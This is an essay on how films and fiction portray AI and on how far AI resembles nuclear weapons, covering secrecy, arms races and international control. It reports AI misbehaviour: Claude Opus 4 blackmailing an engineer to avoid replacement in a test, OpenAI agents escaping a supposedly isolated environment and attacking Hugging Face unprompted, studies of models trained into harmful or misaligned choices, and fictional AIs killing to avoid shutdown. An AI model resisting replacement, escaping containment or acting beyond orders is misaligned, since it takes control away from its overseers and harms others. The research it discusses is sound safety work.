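The Royal Society lists several reasons why film-makers give AI a body: people take humans as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and a film needs actors. A robot is also easier to show on a poster than a system without a body. Well-known exceptions include the worldwide system that runs everything in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the mostly benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels.

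A columnist for Memphis Magazine wrote about AI risk in October 2026, after watching a television interview with Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic. The columnist begins with a real-life *Terminator* and keeps the film's ending, but tells readers to forget robots with automatic firearms, because AI agents would need only to poison or cut off a community's water. The column doesn't explain how an agent would get control of the water, which a sceptic would want to know.

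The film has been just as useful to sceptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites a 2015 essay by the computer scientist Jeff Hawkins called *The Terminator Is Not Coming*. Someone who reads only that title may conclude that AI isn't dangerous because the robot isn't coming. Viewers who expect an angry machine with a gun may also be reassured by a polite chatbot, a mistake "To Serve Man" warns against.

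Defenders of the film can reply that its portrayal of loss of control matters more than the details. Skynet itself is a computer network with no body. The Royal Society also describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or its loss, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public raised the same concern when they discussed machine learning with scientists.

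The reply is right about the stakes, but it doesn't help much with causes or remedies. Someone who takes the film literally will want to ban armed robots. There may be good reasons to do so. An interviewer for Salon mentions a *New Scientist* report that Ukraine tested fully automated drones in a "Terminator mode", in which they killed Russian soldiers without human input. But such a ban would do nothing about a system that has bad goals and acts through email.

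### Machines that follow their orders

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and kills most of the crew, who had planned to disconnect him. The film leaves his reasons open. Arthur C. Clarke later explained in the novel *2010* that officials had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with his basic job of giving accurate information. On that reading, the officials who gave HAL contradictory instructions are to blame.

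Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw HAL as a goal that researchers had failed to meet on time rather than as a warning, according to TechRadar's *Before The Matrix and The Terminator*. In the film, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1992. When that date passed and no such machine existed, Brooks set out to build Cog, a robot that would learn through its body rather than think as a disembodied computer.

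In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American president hands the country's defence to a computer and announces that "the buck stops with Colossus". Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two invent a language that no human understands. Colossus's makers programmed it to stop war, and since people keep starting wars, it takes over the world. In the newspaper column *Weather Watch*, O'Keefe compares Colossus's creator, Dr Forbin, with Sam Altman, because both promise great benefits and warn of what might happen.

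The resemblance between two men's speeches is weak evidence about their machines. The film is more useful as a picture of delegation. The president wants to be rid of a terrible responsibility, and nobody has to trick him into giving it up. But he hands over everything at once, in front of the press, whereas a real government would more likely hand over one task at a time, so there would be no single moment to object.

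The plot of *WarGames* (1983) resembles a danger that Wiener described 23 years earlier. He expected that learning machines would control the launch of weapons. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. In the film, a teenager breaks into WOPR, a military computer, and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. WOPR tries to win it with real missiles. It stops after it plays noughts and crosses against itself without a winner and then finds that none of its war plans produces one.

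Wiener might not have trusted that happy ending. He pointed out that noughts and crosses has so few moves that a player can work them all out, while there is no complete theory of war. However long a machine studied a simplified war, it might learn only about the simplified version.

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights activist, told Salon in June 2026 that *WarGames* was one of his favourite films but did not show what had frightened him as a child. He had feared that a flock of seagulls would look like missiles and set off an automatic launch and automatic retaliation. He said the same thing could happen if people put an error-prone AI into a system that kills too quickly for anyone to review its decisions. He concluded that "the problem is the nukes", though he allowed that an intelligent villain might make the public reconsider automated warfare.

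Doctorow overstates how automatic a nuclear launch is, at least in the United States, where a president still has to order it. He is right that a false alarm can happen without a scheming computer. But his conclusion doesn't quite follow, because adding a system that makes new kinds of error, or leaves people less time to notice them, can make the same weapons more dangerous. Doctorow himself worries that commanders use AI as an "accountability sink", blaming the machine for decisions they made. That danger hardly appears in *WarGames*, where WOPR does cause most of the trouble.

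### The pleasing companion

Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to regard it with love. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with an AI that makes no threats. Samantha, the operating system on his computer, is funny and attentive and puts his life in order. Then he learns that she is talking to thousands of other people and loves hundreds of them, and eventually she leaves.

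When OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, Altman posted the word "her", apparently as praise. Scarlett Johansson, who played Samantha, complained that one of the voices sounded like her own, and OpenAI stopped using it. E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), which the Royal Society recounts, tells a darker version of the story. Its hero, Nathanael, courts a beautiful woman called Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, goes mad and kills himself.

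Nathanael is fooled into thinking Olimpia is human, but Theodore knows from the start that Samantha is software and falls in love anyway. This makes *Her* the better comparison for chatbots, and it suggests that a label reading "this is an AI" won't protect everybody. But the film understates the commercial risk. The company that made Samantha barely appears, and Samantha ends the relationship herself. A firm that sells companionship by monthly subscription has a strong financial incentive to make sure its product never leaves a customer.

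### Rules that fail

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers. He called the fear of this the "Frankenstein complex", and he gave his own robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

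In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. There is danger near the selenium, and because the robot is expensive, its makers have strengthened the third law, which requires it to protect itself. The robot approaches until the danger outweighs the order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up running in circles. The men break the deadlock only when one of them risks his own life, which triggers the first law's requirement to protect humans.

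Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the Cambridge project, found it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report had referred to Asimov's laws, and remarked that "if Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" The first law could even justify Colossus taking over the world, because it forbids a robot from letting humans come to harm through inaction, and humans keep starting wars.

The laws also make the engineering look too easy. Asimov's robot-makers can build a rule into a brain, but developers have to train a language model and hope that the training generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do something unethical to reach a goal. In tests very like those examples, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained careful ethical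 reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product on a limited set of situations, but the result supports Asimov's suspicion that a list of forbidden acts isn't enough.

### Hopes, fears and control

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works, including nonfiction, and grouped what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

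| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Whether each hope turns into its matching fear depends on whether people keep control. The president in *Colossus* wants dominance over his enemies but gets an uprising. Theodore gets gratification but risks alienation. In the 1962 film *The Creation of the Humanoids*, a scientist transfers human memories into artificial bodies, which offers a kind of immortality but leaves it unclear who has survived.

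The scheme shows why one invention can attract both wild promises and wild warnings, often from the same person. But Wiener's bottle factory doesn't obviously fit it. The owner goes bankrupt even though the machine neither turns against him nor makes him redundant. This is the kind of failure that most concerns many AI researchers, but storytellers seem to have found it less interesting than revolt, except in fairy tales.

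The Royal Society's report came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It describes popular portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West as either too hopeful or too gloomy, and warns that they may distort public debate, research funding and regulation. The Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction. The experts recommended a wider range of stories and authors, more public discussion and more openness about uncertainty, but they didn't want anybody to control the stories.

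These judgments come from a discussion among well-informed people, not from measurements of audiences. A wider range of stories also wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. If AI is dangerous, more stories about robot cats would reassure people without reducing the danger.

### Stories as training data

Stories about AI may now influence AI systems as well as people. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, including novels, film plots and arguments about AI, and a model may learn from it how an AI is likely to behave. Fortune (2025) reported a test reminiscent of *2001*. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model often resorted to blackmail.

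Kutasov and colleagues now think that their safety training had not prepared the model for such situations, so it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs, most likely from science fiction. They trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. With a larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 per cent. Leistner (2026) reported the explanation for Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, a headline that overstates the certainty of the research. Training on good stories may reduce misbehaviour even if bad stories didn't cause it.

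Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. The added text described situations similar to some of these but not others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, similar situations in added text | Misaligned choices, no similar situations |
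|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly made a difference, and good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The effect of the added hostile text was small and didn't carry over to the other questions. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent is little evidence of a preference for bad behaviour. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra hostile text even behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers' filter removed villains like HAL along with most other discussion of AI, so the result can't separate the influence of films from that of news reports or safety research.

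A helpful character may influence an AI more than a hostile machine does. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, further on 6,000 short stories that contained only humans. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful person, who then begins to give subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models copied characters who resemble a helpful assistant more readily than dismissive ones. The study didn't test film villains, but if the pattern holds for them, HAL would be a worse influence on a chatbot than the Terminator, because he is courteous and competent until the crew turns against him.

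## How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

In *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, computers are dangerous because they control nuclear weapons. Many people now compare AI itself to the weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors*, Nerlich quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who calls the analogy "terrible" because rules inspired by nuclear weapons won't stop people from building powerful AI, but will protect technology companies from competition.

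### What people claim

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, or that it offers great benefits along with great dangers. They may also mean that its makers are warning about their own work, or that rival states both want it and fear each other. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a person could fear that AI will help someone design a deadly virus and still think that talk of a race with China is an excuse for avoiding regulation.

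The best-known claim about scale is a one-sentence statement whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It calls on the whole world to make a priority of lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and it classes that danger with nuclear war and pandemics as "societal-scale risks". It doesn't say that AI extinction and nuclear war are equally likely or that the same remedies would work. The press release added two claims that a signatory could reject. Its headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and needed to make the same effort on AI.

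Hendrycks also said that people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. A popular name for this is an "Oppenheimer moment", after J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. Christopher Nolan, who made the 2023 film about him, said in a remark reprinted by TechRadar that leading AI researchers used the phrase about themselves and were looking to history to learn their responsibilities. According to Quartz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase to warn of an alien intelligence more powerful than humans.

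In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* collects these and similar statements.

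The researchers Coxon and Hubinger are warning about something that hasn't happened, so Leo Szilard is a closer comparison for them than Oppenheimer. Szilard, a physicist, was trying to keep nuclear discoveries secret six years before Hiroshima. Oppenheimer called the bomb "an evil thing" in October 1945, after it had destroyed two cities.

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, retells a scene from Nolan's *Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he feels he has blood on his hands, and Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. That reply can comfort an AI engineer only if someone else decides what the system does and can be blamed for it, which is not the case if the system acts without orders.

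### From fission to Hiroshima

Szilard, a Hungarian who had escaped the Nazi persecution of Jews, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. A neutron would strike an atom's nucleus and release two more neutrons, which would strike two more nuclei, and so on. If the number of reactions doubles at every step, it passes a hundred billion billion after 67 steps:

2⁶⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰

If each reaction causes fewer than one further reaction on average, the process dies out, so the number of neutrons each nucleus released mattered a great deal.

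*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Szilard quickly saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, partly because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of any element that would sustain the reaction.

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission. Szilard asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about where this might lead. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. AI researchers who disagree about superintelligence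 could describe their dispute the same way.

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying he might cable later about withholding results. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group had found the same thing, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its paper. At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Scientists would still send their papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

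Leading British physicists supported the plan, but the French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy in science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His team also thought that copies would reach Germany anyway, and that the team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken American news release had convinced them that the secret was already out. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after publication.

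Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold the result. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which was very hard to get. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement in 1940 and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to vet papers, and within a few weeks it controlled everything that Americans published on fission, with no government involvement.

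Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. At first it led only to a slow committee, whose head filed away a British report on how to make a bomb. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The United States spent $15 million in the three years before it committed itself fully in September 1942, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. Scientific work accounted for only 8 per cent of the cost, and building the plants for about two-thirds.

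The Manhattan Project leaked badly. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed design for the plutonium bomb. The Soviets also learned from the secrecy itself. They guessed that America was working on a bomb when the names of famous physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account, then cut a sentence about a problem with reactors from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred that the problem was important.

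The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed about 70,000 people immediately, and the toll doubled within five months. The Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949.

### What Grace and Ord conclude

Katja Grace investigated whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and making it safer. *New report* (2015), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, summarises her findings. Szilard predicted the chain reaction, the bomb's enormous power and its importance in a war with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German programme, but the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The Einstein letter alerted Roosevelt, though the committee it led to doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work on the bomb.

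Szilard was right years in advance but had limited influence. His two projects also conflicted, because telling a government that a weapon is possible gives it a reason to build one. People who warn politicians about superintelligence face the same difficulty, since a politician who believes them may decide that his country must build it first.

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that AI safety work must go on alongside the rest of the research. Some people have suggested building more powerful AI first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord points out that important ideas leaked from the British and American bomb programmes within about two months to two years, even in wartime. If AI ideas leak as fast, rivals will be close behind and the leading team will have almost no time for safety work.

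The advice is sensible, but judging by Ord's own dates, the leader may have more time than he allows. Fuchs handed over detailed plans in 1945, and the Soviets still took until 1949 to build a bomb, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. Likewise, someone who steals an idea for training an AI system still needs the chips to use it. Ord's warning applies best to the theft of a finished model's weights, because the thief can skip the training.

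Ord doesn't expect history to repeat itself. He notes that the world is not on the brink of total war and that AI is not a weapon, and compares his study to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". Zaidi and Dafoe draw a different lesson from the same years, arguing that secrecy can itself cause harm by damaging an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation needs.

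### What scholars use the comparison for

Their study is one of 43 that Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English about the risks or governance of AI that drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that didn't properly examine a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations. She sorted the rest into four problem areas.

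| Problem area | Nuclear source | A lesson some works draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and control | Scientists and governments from 1938 to the early 1950s | Don't count on secrecy to leave time for safety work |
| International security | Cold War rivalry and strategy | Rivals need trust to share complex safety technology |
| International institutions and agreements | Inspection agencies and arms treaties | Combine features of several institutions instead of copying one |
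| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show beforehand that risks are below a set limit |

Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful in at least three ways that don't require the two to be closely alike.

The nuclear comparison supplies concepts that are useful even to people who don't equate AI with a bomb. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of a nuclear arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a team to release a less mature system sooner.

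The comparison with nuclear weapons also offers cautionary lessons, which may depend on how AI differs from them. If inspectors can verify a treaty by counting missiles but can't count copies of a program, negotiators can learn from the comparison to avoid an AI treaty that relies on such counts.

Finally, the comparison can widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. According to Ord, he convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea. If a president could consider that, putting the most powerful AI under international control may not be naive. However, a precedent only makes a proposal respectable, and it can make a bad proposal respectable too. People have also used the Manhattan Project as a precedent for a crash programme to build superintelligence.

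The review shows that scholars use the comparison in these ways, but it is weaker evidence that the comparison is useful. Hatz looked for works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so works by people who think it holds no lessons would rarely be among the 43.

### Where AI differs

Governments can't guard released model weights as they guard uranium, so some scholars would control specialised chips instead. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. But control of uranium ore was not a lasting barrier to building a bomb either. America and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and Ord says this could not have lasted because low-grade ore is so common. The hard part was enriching uranium, which means separating out the rare form that explodes. This took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. A fairer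 comparison is therefore between enriching uranium and training an advanced model, and whether training is as difficult to do and to hide. The answer affects plans for controlling AI, but not how much harm AI could do.

Another objection is that the American government ran the bomb project and controlled nuclear technology afterwards, while private companies started and paid for AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* says this makes the two "polar opposites". Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble. His question assumes that AI is dangerous enough to deserve similar control, so his comparison relies on this difference and isn't refuted by it.

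Private companies are developing AI, whereas the US government ran the Manhattan Project, so a president could not stop AI as easily as he could have closed Los Alamos. This difference hardly affects the comparison with 1939, when nuclear scientists worked in universities and private institutes, competed for credit and, in Joliot's case, worried about funding for a future industry. Szilard's plan to withhold fission research from publication failed because one important laboratory refused to join. A voluntary agreement between AI companies could easily fail in the same way.

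The most common objection to the comparison is that AI has thousands of uses and a nuclear weapon has only one. This is a good reason not to treat all AI as a weapon, but it is a weaker objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology as a whole, which also has peaceful uses. Joliot's team expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. However, inspectors can tell a power station from a warhead, whereas the same AI model may help one person write an essay and another break into a bank.

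Critics also say that AI develops too quickly for nuclear history to be much use. Speed is a strong reason not to copy nuclear treaties and agencies, since a company may release several new models before diplomats agree on an agenda. But the 1940s can still offer lessons, because the first working bomb came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Whether a technology arrives suddenly can also depend on how progress is measured. Ord says that plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight, but that a plutonium bomb probably still cost more than the same explosive power in TNT.

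A Newsweek analysis, relayed in Kurir's *TRI ZNAKA UPOZORENJA Veštačka inteligencija je stigla do Openhajmerove dileme*, points to a less familiar difference, which is that nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that the risk was negligible, and a formal report later confirmed it. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is guessing when he puts the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25 per cent.

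Before the first atomic test, physicists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Some opponents of AI regulation overlook this when they argue that the atmosphere didn't catch fire, so today's fears are probably exaggerated too. The physicists' calculation was still no guarantee, because wartime secrecy prevented outside review. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times its predicted force because scientists at Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Experts made that mistake about a reaction they had studied for years. No such calculation exists for AI, which makes it harder to be confident that a system is safe.

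### No Hiroshima

Several works in Hatz's review argue that nothing has united opinion about AI as Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. The incidents of July to September 2026 weaken this objection to the comparison but don't remove it. Cho's *AI’s dangerous rush is already raising alarms* connects these incidents with Oppenheimer's remorse. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, without being ordered to. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents in four and a half days. In September, with Coxon's warning still in the news, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model because of safety concerns.

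Hiroshima left no doubt that the atomic bomb worked, but the evidence that people could lose control of AI is easier to dispute. Those who fear this can now point to an attack on a real company, instead of a laboratory experiment or a film. However, the attack killed nobody, and the public learned about it mainly from technical reports. Someone who regards AI as ordinary software can read those reports as describing a test that was poorly isolated.

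The objection also exaggerates how much Hiroshima settled. The bombing showed that the weapon was possible and how terrible it was, but governments disagreed about what to do. The Soviet Union responded by expanding its own programme, and the early American plan for international control failed. A worse AI disaster might likewise convince everyone that the technology is powerful and make some governments want it more.

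The attack on Hugging Face may be closer to the French paper of April 1939. That paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, as Szilard had wanted. It also led several of them to approach their governments, and the race he had hoped to prevent began.

### The trouble with "arms race"

Politicians and journalists often describe competition in AI, especially between the United States and China, as an arms race. The scholars in Hatz's review tend to reject the phrase for AI as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. In an arms race, each side's weapons make the other less safe, so each has a reason to build more. A hospital in Shanghai that uses AI to find tumours earlier doesn't make anyone in Ohio less safe. Many of these scholars still think armies could race to build AI weapons, and some prefer "technology race" for the wider competition.

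The phrase can also encourage the behaviour it describes, since people who believe they are in a race have a reason to hurry. *Are you really in a race?* gives two examples of Americans who wrongly believed they were in one. Many scientists joined the bomb project because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first, but Germany had decided in 1942 against a project on that scale. In the late 1950s the United States hurried to build long-range missiles to close a supposed gap with the Soviet Union, which decided in 1958 not to build up its own. Both efforts mainly led to dangerous weapons being built sooner.

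Ord defends the scientists' decision about Germany. He argues that they couldn't know what the Germans had decided, that Germany had enough industry to build a bomb, and that a world in which only Hitler had one would have been appalling. He concedes that signs of American work probably sped up the German programme slightly. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

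Ord's defence is harder to apply to the period when the danger from Germany was passing. CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a notable exception. Many of the scientists had started because they feared Germany, but most kept working as it collapsed. An AI company or government that says it must hurry because of a competitor could be asked what evidence about that competitor would make it slow down.

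## Which nuclear-age policies have been proposed for AI?

The United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret crash programme, and in 1946 it offered to hand its monopoly to an international body. When the offer failed, the nuclear powers came to rely on deterrence, inspections, and keeping bomb materials from everyone else. People have since proposed an AI version of each of these policies. Someone who wants governments to treat AI like nuclear weapons may therefore want one country to develop it first, or may want to prevent any country from doing so.

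### International ownership

Oppenheimer helped to write the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Power stations and bombs both depend on uranium mines, and much of the same machinery can serve either purpose. The report argued that if every country ran its own mines and plants, inspectors would have to guess which countries were secretly preparing for war. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

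Cheating would then be easy to recognise. A country that dug its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the uranium, and if it seized one of the authority's plants, that would alarm other countries before it had time to build a bomb.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

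*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises the work of Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who blame the plan's failure on the early Cold War, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Soviets had a point, because if the scheme had broken down halfway, they would have opened their mines to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb. But if the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, they would have had only Stalin's word that he wasn't building any. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and it isn't obvious that fairer drafting would have solved that.

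Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in this history, because between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. A similar shock might briefly lead people to take bold proposals for AI just as seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case and that the historical record may be biased.

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the idea of international control for AI and other emerging technologies, though they concede that it has no modern precedent and that governments would lose a good deal of sovereignty. An international authority for AI might own the largest data centres and license smaller ones. The warning signal could carry over quite well, since any unlicensed data centre above a certain size would break the rules, whatever it was used for. The handover would be harder, because the American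 government owned what it was offering to give away in 1946, whereas today it would first have to buy or seize the data centres from private companies.

The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan applies to AI almost unchanged. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should trade the threat of throttling for an agreement on pace that binds both countries. The threat may get China to negotiate, but it could also make the terms look like another attempt to preserve American dominance. For now, the United States is not making an offer like Baruch's. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the country's technological lead with China.

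### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest job. Countries keep their own nuclear industries and let the agency's inspectors check that nobody is diverting material to bombs. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any and to accept these inspections. In return, these countries may have peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with bombs have promised to work towards disarmament.

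Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. A plant reports how much material it holds, and inspectors measure samples, attach seals and install cameras. They then do a sum:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find 508, 12 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the agency estimates that eight could be enough for a bomb. The gap may be a measurement error. If nobody can explain it, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

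In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the agency as a model. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has made the same comparison, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

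Comparing stock at the start and end of the year doesn't work for trained models, because copying a model leaves the original in place. If an employee copies a company's only model for a foreign government, the company's count is still one. Any useful inspection would have to check something other than the number of models, such as who has access to them, how they behave in tests, or how many chips a company owns.

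Critics also point out that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules. In 1993 it reported North Korea to the Security Council, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. The inspectors did notice that something was wrong, so this complaint is more about enforcement than inspection. Enforcement would be even harder for AI. Most of the IAEA's inspections take place in countries without the bomb, while the countries that have it are exempt from most of the treaty's checks. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect the most powerful countries most closely. Both countries can veto any Security Council response to the agency's findings.

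Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an alternative called "NPT+", in which a limited group of countries would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use, and share the benefits with the rest. This would need less intrusive inspection, but it would formally divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it, and a similar division has caused resentment of the original treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the time has come for such an agreement. They argue that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both had decided that they didn't want the bomb to spread. Washington and Beijing, they say, have no comparable understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

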